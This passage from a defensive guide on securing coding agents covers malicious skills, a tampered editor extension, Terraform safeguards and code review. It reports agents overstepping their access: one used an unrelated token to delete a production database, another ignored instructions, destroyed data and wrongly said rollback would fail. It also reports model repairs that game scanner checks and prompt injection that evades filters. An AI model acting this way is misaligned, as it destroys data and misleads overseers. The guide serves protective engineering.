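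A skill can also become malicious after a team has checked it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs found on the skills.sh registry. Attackers copied existing skills, left the copies harmless while they gained users, and later added instructions to steal credentials. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installs, but that total includes repeat installs, so the number of users is lower. Pinning a skill to its reviewed version would have kept the later change out.

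Even a skill without a hostile author can be dangerous, as the skills that told agents to run the unregistered package react-codeshift showed.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. At most 5,000 users received one. An attacker had used a stolen credential to put the copies directly in the cache that serves the downloads, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Anthropic had not published them, and they never appeared on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace.

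The attack began with logs of coding-agent sessions that Cursor had shared with a supplier, Fireworks, which exposed the access key. The attacker copied the logs, found credentials in a few of them, and used those to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, which held more credentials. A session log can contain anything the agent read or printed, so a team should protect its logs like any other store of secrets and remove credentials from them before sharing.

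The extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up permanent remote login. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the remote login setup failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. The damage could have been much greater, because an extension has the same permissions as the editor and the person using it. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, notes that this gives a tampered extension immediate access to local files. Uninstalling the extension was not always enough, because it left background scripts running.

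Comparing the file's hash with that of the copy on Open VSX would have exposed the alteration. Checking the publisher's name or pinning the version number would not have helped the affected users, because the altered copies carried the genuine name and a plausible version. Installers rarely compare hashes with a second source, so a company that wants this check has to keep its own verified copies.

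Editors can also recommend extensions that don't exist. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* found that the AI editors Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity had inherited a list of recommended extensions, some of which had names that weren't registered on Open VSX. An attacker could have registered one of those names, and the editor would have recommended the attacker's extension. Slopsquatting also exploits recommendations of unregistered names, but in that case a model invents the names instead of an outdated list supplying them.

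### What filters miss

Filters are meant to detect hostile text before it reaches the agent. Some search for keywords, some use a second language model as a judge, and others monitor the model's internal activity for signs that new instructions have displaced the original ones. Etteib and colleagues point out that many defences against prompt injection depend on a clear boundary between instructions and data. An issue title is data, at least in principle, but a skill consists entirely of instructions, so a malicious line in it looks like the lines around it.

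Their own detector uses a small model to rank the passages of a skill by how much of the model's attention they attract, then has a stronger model judge the top ten. In a test with 21 malicious skills, the planted passage was among the top ten 95% of the time, against 86% for a keyword search, a difference of two skills. When the full system missed an attack, the planted passage had usually reached the stronger model, which wrongly judged it safe.

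False alarms are a bigger problem, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a registry of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, it would flag

0.95 × 160 + 0.05 × 99,840 = 152 + 4,992 = 5,144

skills, and only 3% of those would be malicious. The numbers are illustrative, but the initial scan by Liu and colleagues did little better, at 157 out of 4,287, or 3.7%. People who see almost nothing but false alarms soon stop reading them.

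A registry's own scanning doesn't guarantee that the skills it hosts are safe. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claim to have security checks. Attackers can often run the same scanners before they publish and reword whatever gets flagged.

In Khan's demonstration, the planted text was a request to install a helper tool, which is common in legitimate documentation. The harmful code was in the package, so a filter that scanned only the issue could not have reliably detected the attack. Filters are useful for reducing the number of attacks that reach an agent, provided other limits still restrict the agent when one gets through.

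### A procedure and its costs

1. Run any agent that reads public text in a job with no secrets and no shell. Its output should have a fixed form, such as a label from a list and a draft reply, which a second job without a model checks and applies. The agent then can't run a reporter's example to confirm a bug, so a maintainer has to do that or start another agent in a sandbox. Requiring a maintainer to start the triage agent is safer still, but reporters wait longer for a first answer, which defeats much of the purpose.

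2. Give agents read-only tokens for a single repository by default. Changes go through a separate job or a person, which adds a job to each run. An agent with such a token also can't look up code or documentation in the organisation's other private repositories, so somebody has to supply what it needs.

3. Build releases on a clean machine, with no cache that other workflows can write to. Khan puts the cost at a few minutes of build time. Publish test versions from a separate account under a separate package name, which means that existing testers have to switch packages once.

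4. Review instruction files as code. A named person approves every change to rules files, skills, agent settings and editor tasks, and to the scripts they call, and the agent itself can't edit them. This slows down developers who adjust these files often, as many do. To limit the interruptions, a team can let individuals keep harmless preferences, such as the tone of replies, in personal settings outside the repository.

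5. Open unfamiliar projects in a disposable container or virtual machine without credentials, and do so before answering the trust prompt. The developer has to set up tools again each time and can't push changes from inside.

6. Keep a list of approved skills, plugins and extensions, and install them from internal copies that someone has reviewed. Pin each copy by hash, turn automatic updates off and, because of flaws like Plugin4Shell, confirm that the installer received the pinned version. Somebody has to read every update, including the text of skills, and developers wait longer for new features. Security fixes also arrive late unless they get the same exception from the waiting period as urgent package updates.

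7. Replace long-lived publishing tokens with credentials that expire after each run. Cline now does this on npm. If a token leaks, try to use the old one after revoking it, because a management page may not list every token. Setting up the short-lived credentials takes some work for each registry, and the test takes minutes.

A small project can avoid much of this work by not running agents on public issues. Cline removed its triage workflows on the day Khan published his findings, and says any future automation there will be read-only and have no shell access.

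## Letting agents change infrastructure code

A coding agent that controls a company's servers and databases can do serious damage even if nobody has tricked it. Infrastructure as code controls those systems through text files, which an agent edits like any others. A one-line edit can delete a database or give strangers access to it, and this may not be obvious from the line itself.

### Files, state, plan and apply

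Terraform, the most widely used tool of this kind, reads files that list the resources a project should have, such as databases, networks and permissions. It keeps a state file, which records the real resources it manages and matches each one to an entry in those files. The command `terraform plan` compares the files with the state and the resources' current settings, then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete to make the resources match the files. `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state.

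Terraform manages only what the state file records. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything again. If somebody swaps in another project's state, a destroy command deletes that project's resources.

Terraform files describe the desired result, and Terraform works out the steps to reach it with the help of a provider, a plugin for a particular cloud service. The provider can change some settings on a running resource, but to change others it has to delete the resource and create a new one, and the edited line doesn't show which will happen.

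Permission changes can also be hard to spot in an edit. Suppose the online shop's files use a variable to set which group can read invoices, and an edit in another file changes that variable from `billing` to `all-staff`. The edit contains no reference to invoices or access, but the plan lists the changed access policy.

### One line that deletes a database

Suppose a security scanner warns that the shop's order database, which runs on Amazon's RDS service, is not encrypted. A developer asks an agent to fix it, and the reviewer sees this change:

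```
- storage_encrypted = false
+ storage_encrypted = true
```

It looks like a plain improvement, and it makes the warning go away. But RDS cannot encrypt an existing database in place, so the plan, shortened here, reads:

```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
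```

Applying this plan would delete the database and create an empty one. Whether a copy of the orders survives depends on lines outside the edit, such as the setting that makes AWS take a final snapshot. The safe method is to make an encrypted copy of a snapshot, restore a new database from that copy and switch the shop over.

A tired reviewer could overlook the replacement in a long plan, but a program won't. `terraform show -json` turns a saved plan into structured data with a list of actions for each resource, and a replacement contains both `delete` and `create`. Open Policy Agent, a free tool that checks structured data against written rules, could stop the change with this one:

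```
package main

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

The rule works whatever causes the deletion, such as a changed setting, a removed entry or a new module version. A rule for real use would cover every type of resource that holds data.

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes such a plan fail. But the setting is in the files the agent edits, and it has no effect if somebody removes the whole database entry. Deletion protection in AWS is stronger because AWS blocks the deletion, although a person or agent with sufficient permissions can turn it off first.

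Plans also have gaps. Terraform cannot determine some values until it applies the change, so the plan marks them as unknown. If an edit attaches a server to an existing role, the plan shows the role's name but not everything the role permits.

### How secure model-written files are

Security scanners such as Checkov and Trivy check infrastructure files for known faults, such as storage that anyone can read. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 files written by language models and 634 written by people. Small files get more warnings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. The models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource as the human ones across all 12 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. The ratio was highest for files with a single resource, at 4.9. For files with twenty or more resources, it was 1.4, which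 could be due to chance.

More than half of Shaw's 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so many warnings came from models following the prompt. With those prompts excluded, every configuration's warning rate was still at least 2.4 times that of the human-written files. Those files came from three public repositories of reference and production-style infrastructure, which may be tidier than what most companies run. The models also had only one attempt, without the scanners and tests that an agent could use.

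How secure the files appear depends heavily on the scanner. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026), files that Claude Opus 4 wrote with detailed security instructions passed Trivy 92.5% of the time and Checkov 23.1% of the time. Shaw's comparison with human-written files is more informative than any pass rate because the same scanners checked both groups.

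Evidence from real projects is less alarming but less direct. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe collected 349,156 infrastructure pull requests from public GitHub repositories for *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026). The number with traces of an agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. The typical agent request was about four times as long as a human one, which gives reviewers more chances to miss a problem.

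A language model labelled the changes, and the researchers corrected its results using a human audit. When an agent could be identified only from the commits, 14.2% of pull requests broadened someone's permissions, compared with 9.8% of human pull requests, but the difference could be due to chance. Human pull requests looked more likely to destroy stored data (8.5%, against 4.5% and 1.6% for the two groups of agent pull requests). This result is uncertain because the sample used to test the labels contained only three destructive changes.

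Barrak and colleagues also matched 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repositories and found wasteful or poorly organised configurations in 10.4% of the agent pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones. Barrak and colleagues weren't looking for security faults, so this doesn't contradict Shaw. The result suggests that the repository and the task influence quality at least as much as the author does.

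### Repairs that satisfy the scanner

Teams can also ask a model to fix what a scanner finds. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three models on 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. A repair passed if the file was still readable, the original warning was gone and there were no new ones. With a single attempt, 32% to 50% of repairs passed. When the models received the scanner's results and could try twice more, 68% to 92% did.

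In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to encrypt a server's disk but removed the server's public address instead. That sounds like a security improvement, and a reviewer might have accepted it. The model used the scanner's feedback to make the right fix on its second attempt.

Checkov's output guided the repairs and was also used to evaluate them, so the higher figures show that models can pass its checks, but not that the results are safe to apply. For example, the edit that would delete the shop's orders meets all three of Chauhan's conditions.

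Repairs can also remove a warning without fixing the problem. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) collected 96 repairs from each of three older models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83.3% of repairs cleared the targeted warning, but only 10.4% of the files passed a full scan and 39.6% produced a valid plan. Those two low figures overstate the models' failures because the prompt told the models to leave unrelated parts alone, so old warnings remained. Many of the real-world files also could not produce a plan in the test environment even before the repair.

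The results for real-world repairs were more troubling. Of the repairs whose plans the researchers could compare with the originals, 57% to 71% cleared the warning without fixing the fault, depending on the model, though the numbers are small (10 of 14 for Gemini). In nine of these failed repairs, a permission that covered every resource was still in place. A rule therefore needs to examine the permissions in the plan, and a cleared warning is not enough reason to approve a repair.

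### Three deletions of production data

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, describes how Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, on 26 February 2026. Grigorev was adding a second website to the same Terraform setup to save $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two apart. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the command and told the agent to delete the duplicates.

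Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state with the old one, which described the live platform. It then described `terraform destroy` as cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the database, its automatic snapshots, the network and the load balancers. AWS staff found a snapshot that customers can't see and restored the data 24 hours later.

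The agent erred by swapping the state and running a destroy command without checking that the listed resources were the duplicates. This was possible only because its credentials allowed it to delete production, it could run Terraform without approval, and the database had no deletion protection. Grigorev blames himself for delegating all this to the agent. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

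In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS destroyed data without using Terraform, so no check on Terraform plans could have prevented it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how the agent was working on a test environment when a login failed. It looked for other credentials and found a token for the hosting provider Railway in an unrelated file, then used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database.

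The deletion was the agent's own mistake, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. But the token gave access to the customer's whole account, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens steered users towards too much access. PocketOS's founder blamed Railway's design more than the model because one call removed both the data and the backups, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway recovered the database from its own off-site copies and extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

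The Replit case of July 2025 shows that written instructions give little protection. The founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had told Replit's agent not to change anything and had given it eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr. The agent still deleted his production database, which it could do because development and production shared one database. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data, although the agent had told him a rollback wouldn't work. Replit has since given development and production separate databases, and its agent now reads production data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation.

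None of the three deletions went through a pull request, so studies of pull requests can't measure how often such deletions happen. Tests in simulated environments give examples but no reliable rate. From a partial review of logs from 515 trials, *InfraBench* (2026) lists three destructive file operations, including the deletion of live data from a database copy that the agent was supposed to repair.

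Kaya and colleagues tested how well backups and narrower permissions protect data. They first ran 22 typical mistakes as scripts on four kinds of database, and the vendors' recommended minimum backups restored every protected row. They then gave tasks to agents based on small open models. Recommended permissions for ordinary applications prevented the loss of original data on two systems, Valkey and Kafka, but made almost no difference on four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. Those permissions stop an agent from dropping a table but still let it delete the rows. The breakdown by system was not part of the planned analysis, but the mechanism is simple and plausible.

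The researchers also left an administrator's password in a database table. The model Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34. Stronger models may behave differently, but the PocketOS agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, made the same mistake. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, usually because it ran out of turns. The record of an agent's actions therefore has to come from the database or cloud service.

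### A procedure for infrastructure changes

1. Let the agent edit files and propose a pull request, and have a separate job produce the plan. That job gets credentials that can read the infrastructure but not change it. Even these are sensitive, because state files can contain passwords and a plan can run code from modules and providers. The job should hide secrets before it returns the plan to the agent, and a maintainer should look at a stranger's pull request before starting it.

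2. Give the credentials for changing production only to an apply job, which runs after a person has approved the plan. It should apply the saved plan that passed the checks. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since, in which case the team has to make and check a new one. Keep production tokens off any machine where an agent runs. Small changes take longer this way, and somebody needs a separate emergency login for when the pipeline itself breaks.

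3. Check every plan against rules that the agent can't edit. Block the deletion or replacement of anything that stores data, new public access, permissions that cover all resources, and any attempt to turn off backups or deletion protection. Also block changes to the roles of the plan and apply jobs. If the plan marks a relevant value as unknown, a person has to decide. A ban on all broader permissions would be too strict, because about 24% of the agent pull requests that extended existing infrastructure in Barrak and colleagues' data broadened some permission. Kubernetes can apply similar rules to each change as it reaches the system.

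4. Turn on deletion protection, and keep backups in a separate account that neither the agent nor the apply job can access. Test that they work. Grigorev's system now restores the previous night's backup every day, runs a query on it and then stops the restored database, so he pays only for its storage.

5. Keep the state file in shared storage that saves old versions and allows only one change at a time. Forgetting this is not a peculiarity of agents. In Barrak and colleagues' matched pairs, 7.7% of agent requests and 7.6% of human requests introduced a configuration without shared state.

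6. Hold modules and container images to the same version rules as packages, including the cooldown. Terraform's lockfile covers providers but not modules, so pin a module from a Git repository to a full commit hash and an image to the hash of its contents. A module from a registry can have only an exact version number, and a team that wants a hash has to keep its own copy. Each update needs a fresh plan, since a new module version may replace resources even though the project's own files barely change.

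7. Where possible, put infrastructure changes in their own pull request. When agents added infrastructure changes to a pull request for application code, the median time to merge rose by 13 hours, according to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026). Splitting them lets reviewers concentrate on the plan, but somebody then has to merge the two parts in the right order.

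## Reviewing code that agents write

A program can block a plan that would delete a database, because the plan lists every deletion, but no program can reliably tell whether a new function does what the team wanted or whether the project needed another package. Most projects rely on a second person to make those judgements by reading the change before it goes into the shared repository.

Agents have made code review more important. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* sorts coding tools into six levels by what a person still approves. With a tool-using agent, the developer supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. With an autonomous agent, one level up, a person sees only the finished result, such as a pull request, so review is the first time anyone looks at the work.

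### What a review rule can enforce

Suppose an agent has finished the shop's invoice feature. A reviewer might notice that the code rounds the tax wrongly, which is an ordinary fault. They might also find a line that copies every invoice to an unfamiliar address, which could come from someone using a stolen account. Or they might ask why the change adds a package just to format dates. Unneeded dependencies are easy to miss because they work and pass the tests. The problems come later, when somebody has to keep the package updated or an attacker takes over its publisher's account.

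To make review mandatory, a team protects its main branch, the line of development from which it makes releases. GitHub then refuses changes that break the branch's rules. The basic rule requires only that changes arrive through a pull request, and GitHub notes that nobody necessarily has to approve it. The team sets the number of required approvals separately.

Two more settings prevent an author from getting approval for a harmless change and then adding a harmful commit before merging. One cancels existing approvals when new commits arrive. The other, which Minder's *Branch Protection Rules* also lists among its checks, requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who last pushed. The second setting matters with agents because reviewers often fix a small mistake themselves instead of sending it back. A reviewer who does this has written part of the change,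 so somebody else should approve it.

Administrators can also choose which users, teams and apps may dismiss a review, and they should not include any agents. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes this setting for rulesets, which GitHub recommends for protecting branches.

Review rules are worth testing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, which stops the change. A team can find out which it has by trying to merge a harmless change that a reviewer has rejected.

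All these settings check who approved a change and when. None of them can check whether that person read it.

### Two people, or one person and an agent

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification with graded requirements for how organisations produce software. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for source code. Level 1 requires version control, level 2 a preserved history with a record of how each version came about, and level 3 technical controls that the hosting system enforces. At level 4, two trusted persons, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, must agree to every change on a protected branch. They must agree to the final version, so changes made during the review need review too.

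A trusted person is by definition a human, so level 4 requires two human reviewers if an agent uploads a change under its own identity. If a developer uploads the same code, the developer counts as one of the two trusted people and one reviewer is enough, even if the developer never read it.

SLSA allows an organisation to exempt a "trusted robot" from review permanently if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. It gives Dependabot as an example. A coding agent fits this definition poorly, since anyone who writes its prompt, or in some setups an issue it reads, can change what it does.

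GitHub Copilot's cloud agent works on GitHub's servers and opens pull requests. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This stops a developer from requesting a change and then approving it alone. With one required approval, though, only one person has to look at the code. Requiring two would guarantee two human reviewers as long as only people can approve, but the team would then need at least three members, including the requester.

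A model can now approve a pull request too. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approvals count towards the required number. New commits cancel these approvals, as they would a person's, and administrators can limit them to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own cloud agent (GitHub (2026)). The approval announcement doesn't exclude those pull requests, so a team should test whether Copilot can give the only required approval to its own agent's work before turning the setting on. Either way, such an approval can't count towards SLSA's level 4.

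Copilot's reviewer also reads its instructions from the pull request's own branch. GitHub (2026) made this change in July so that developers could try out new instructions before merging them. A pull request that edits those instruction files can therefore influence its own review. Teams that let Copilot approve anything should exclude these files from what it may approve and have a person read every edit to them.

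### How maintainers handle agents' security changes

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how maintainers treat agents' security-related changes. A keyword search of 33,596 agent pull requests, opened in popular repositories between late 2024 and September 2025, found 2,598 candidates. Two researchers confirmed by hand that 1,293 of them were about security.

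Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security requests they closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other requests. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for security requests and less than 7 minutes for the rest. Security requests received 2.5 comments on average, and the rest received 1.0.

Much of the difference in merge rates comes from the size of the pull requests, although it looks like extra caution. The researchers divided the pull requests into three groups by description length, the only measure of size available for all of them.

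| Length of description | Security requests merged | Other requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Three quarters of the security requests were in the longest group, compared with 29% of other requests. In the two shorter groups, maintainers merged security requests about as often as other requests.

The gap in merge rates between security requests and other requests also depends partly on which agents opened them. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of all requests, and maintainers merged about 86% of its work whether or not it concerned security. But Codex rarely did security work, while Copilot and Devin, whose requests maintainers merged only about half the time, did much more of it. Within individual agents, the gap ranges from 15 percentage points for Claude Code, which had only 67 security requests,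 to slightly below zero for Cursor and Codex. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of security requests, is about 4 points, compared with 15.8 overall.

There is stronger evidence that maintainers spend longer on security changes. Among pull requests with long descriptions, security requests took a median of 16.5 hours and the rest took 5.7 hours, and security requests took longer for all five agents.

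Maintainers of the same repositories merged 79.2% of 634 human-written security pull requests, almost 18 percentage points more than for agents. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that maintainers scrutinize agents' changes more closely. Another possible explanation is that the agents' changes were worse, or that they were larger, since the comparison isn't adjusted for size.

The study examined what rejected requests had in common but didn't classify reviewers' reasons for rejecting them. Rejected requests changed 2,720 lines on average, compared with 1,873 for merged ones, and had longer titles. Security words in the title, such as "password", made little difference. The study's most accurate model based on titles and descriptions predicted 71% of outcomes, but always guessing "merged" would have been right 62% of the time. Rejections therefore depend mostly on other things,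 such as the code or the maintainers' plans for the project. Still, an agent's operator who wants a change accepted has good reason to keep it small.

### Whether agents write less secure code

A merged change can still be insecure, so merge rates don't measure security. To measure security more directly, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a free scanner that searches code for risky patterns, on each repository in the SWE-chat data before and after every commit. They then counted the new warnings in the files that each commit changed.

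Commits in which the agent had written almost all the code introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for commits with only human-written code and 0.15 for those with code from both. The researchers put the rate for agent-written code at 3.8 times the human-only rate. Agent-written commits also removed existing warnings twice as often as human-only ones (0.08 against 0.04 per 1,000 lines), but this offsets only a small part of the difference.

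A third of the new warnings were about movable version tags in GitHub Actions. These tags are a supply-chain weakness, but they have little to do with how well an agent writes program logic. The published breakdown combines all commits, so it doesn't show how much the tags contribute to the difference. They could contribute a lot, because agents tend to write such tags from memory.

Line counts may also distort the rates. The rate across all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only figure. An average that low means almost all the lines compared came from commits that contain human-written code, even though agents wrote nearly everything in 41% of sessions. Some of those commits may include large generated or copied files, which would add many lines but few warnings and make human code look safer than it is.

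The two groups also didn't consist of the same people doing the same tasks. A developer may let an agent write all of a weekend prototype but work by hand on a payment system. The researchers adjusted their cost comparison for the type of task and project, but report no such adjustment for the security comparison. In addition, about 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

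Scanners miss problems too. Semgrep can flag a database query built from a customer's raw input, but it has no built-in rule that customers may see only their own invoices. A page that shows everyone's invoices to any logged-in user could therefore pass without a warning. A hostile change that uses only ordinary functions, such as one that sends data to a new address, could pass as well. Scanners also flag some code that no attacker can reach.

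These results are a good reason to scan every commit that an agent writes, but they are weak evidence that an agent would introduce nearly four times as many exploitable flaws as a person doing the same job.

### Approvals without reading

GitHub records an approval the same way whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or two seconds. Amplifying found that 56% of merged pull requests from agents had no human reviewer other than the author, but this figure doesn't show how many of the rest were reviewed carelessly.

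In the data from Siddiq and colleagues, the median Codex pull request that didn't concern security closed in about a minute, which is too short to read much code. But a developer can read Codex's change before opening the pull request, so a quick merge doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it. The data also ends in September 2025.

SWE-chat has newer evidence, though it concerns developers accepting code from their own agents rather than reviewers approving it. When the agent wrote almost everything, developers committed 65.0% of the lines it produced, compared with 55.9% when both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny. Developers objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts in both cases, so they weren't accepting everything. But these objections don't show that developers read the code, since they can complain that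 a button doesn't work without reading it.

Reviewers probably often approve changes without reading them, but none of these figures measures how often. A team can roughly estimate this for itself by comparing the size of each change with the time the reviewer had it open, since someone who approves 1,000 lines after two minutes has not read them. If the tool doesn't record that time, the team can use the time between the request and the approval.

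### When the queue outgrows the reviewer

Many reviewers skim because they have too much to review. A simple queueing model shows how quickly this can happen. Assume that one reviewer handles changes in the order they arrive, that changes arrive at random times, and that review times vary randomly around an average (in technical terms, an M/M/1 queue with Poisson arrivals and exponential review times). If the reviewer can handle c changes a day and a arrive, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

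1 / (c − a) days.

For a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day, this gives:

| Changes arriving per day | Average time per change | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 8 to 9.5 changes a day is an increase of less than a fifth, but it makes the average wait four times as long. At exactly ten, the queue still grows in the long run, because the reviewer can't make up for hours when there was nothing to review.

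Repeat reviews use up capacity too. If the reviewer sends back one in five changes at each review, the average change needs 1.25 reviews, so eight new changes a day mean ten reviews and the queue never reaches a steady length. The rule that cancels approvals after new commits adds more reviews, and requiring two human reviewers for every agent-uploaded change doubles the number.

Changes get through review faster when reviewers share a queue. If two reviewers each handle their own eight changes a day, a change takes 0.5 days on average to get through review. If both take changes from a single queue of sixteen a day, the average falls to 0.28 days, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog. However, both reviewers then have to know all the code.

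Real queues are likely to be worse than the model predicts. One developer can start several agents and open all their pull requests within an hour, which lengthens the wait. The model also assumes that reviewers keep reading at the same speed. Under pressure, a reviewer may read half as carefully and handle twenty changes a day. The queue then disappears and the team's statistics improve, but more faults get through.

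To keep reviewers below about 80% of their capacity, a team can limit how many pull requests from agents each developer may have open. It can also require developers to read their agents' work before asking for a review. This leaves developers less time to start new tasks, but they are in the best position to notice that an agent misunderstood their instructions.

### Review by another model

A model can review changes at any hour without getting tired, so it is an obvious way to deal with a long review queue. It adds less if it misses the same faults as the other reviewer.

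Suppose two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all faults, and r is the correlation between their misses. Both miss a fault with probability

m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their errors are independent (a correlation of 0), both miss 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or about 20%. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed, so 30% get through.

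A model reviewer may share the authoring agent's errors. Different companies' models invent many of the same package names, which suggests that they also share other misconceptions. The reviewer also reads the description that the agent wrote, including any wrong assumption in it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) warns that if an agent writes both the code and its tests, both can rest on the same mistake.

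A person and a model probably have less in common, but the person may read a change less carefully if Copilot has already marked it as ready to approve. Suppose this raises the share of faults the person misses from 30% to 60%. At a correlation of 0.5, the two together would miss about 29%, hardly better than the 30% a careful person would miss alone. The team can avoid this by hiding the model's verdict until the person has finished reviewing.

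Published measurements of AI reviewers help little in choosing these numbers. GitHub's announcement doesn't give figures for how many faults Copilot misses or how often it raises a false alarm. Siddiq and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a predictor of maintainers' decisions, and it identified only 18% of the rejected pull requests. Its overall accuracy of 60% was slightly worse than guessing "merged" every time. But GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and saw only the title and description, so the result is almost no evidence of how well a current model that reads the code would do.

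A team can measure its own reviewer's detection rate by assembling about 40 changes with known faults and mixing them with sound ones. A random sample can contain too few defects to be useful. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 changes are defective, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two defective changes, and missing one would halve the measured detection rate. Even with 40 faulty changes, a measured rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The faults should resemble those the team worries about, including unneeded packages and quietly widened permissions.

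Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for such a test. If each approves 90% of changes, they will agree on 82% by chance alone, so an agreement rate of 90% is only eight percentage points above chance.

Attackers can also revise a hostile change until it passes review by a similar model, as they can with a registry's scanner. A model's review is therefore more useful for flagging problems than for approving changes. A person can check a flagged problem in a few minutes, but letting the model's approval replace human review removes the only reader who might have been suspicious.

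### Does a person have to read every line?

The argument for reviewing every change is that attackers choose where to hide. The Miasma worm disguised its commit as a routine dependency update, and any class of changes that nobody reads would be an obvious place to hide the next malicious commit. A short, routine edit can also do great harm, for example by making customers' invoices public.

When a rule requires people to review more code than they can read, they approve changes without reading them, and the record doesn't distinguish these approvals from real ones. A reviewer who is supposed to read 20,000 lines a day will skim all of them, including the 50 that need careful review.

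Tiered review could be enough for many teams. Jarmak recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, so formatting tools, tests, scanners and package lookups run first, and people see a change only after it has passed. An agent's report that it has finished can't replace these checks. In one set of trials Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks.

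After the automatic checks, the amount of human reading depends on what the change could damage. A workable division might look like this:

| Kind of change | Human review |
|---|---|
| Colours, layout and wording of the user interface | A person reads one in ten, chosen at random |
| Ordinary program code | One person reads the whole change |
| Login, payments, dependencies, workflows, permissions and agents' instruction files | Two people read every line |

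A change's review tier should depend on its file paths and scanner results, under rules that the agent can't edit. It shouldn't depend on the agent's description, because an agent can describe a change wrongly and an attacker can do so on purpose. A change that touches several tiers gets the strictest review. Random sampling also deters attackers less than one might hope. If an attacker submits five hostile changes, the chance that a person reads at least one of them is only 41%.

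If a team has eight changes a day, with 30% in the first tier, 60% in the second and 10% in the third, it needs about 6.6 reviews a day. Assigning one reviewer to every change would take eight reviews, and assigning two would take sixteen. However, a project that leaves some changes unread can't claim SLSA's level 4, which makes no exception for low-risk changes. Organisations whose customers require that level have to find more reviewers or slow their agents down.

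#### Proofs in place of reading

A more radical proposal is to have a machine prove that the code is correct. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof tool checks that the code meets it for every possible input. People then review the specification instead of the code.

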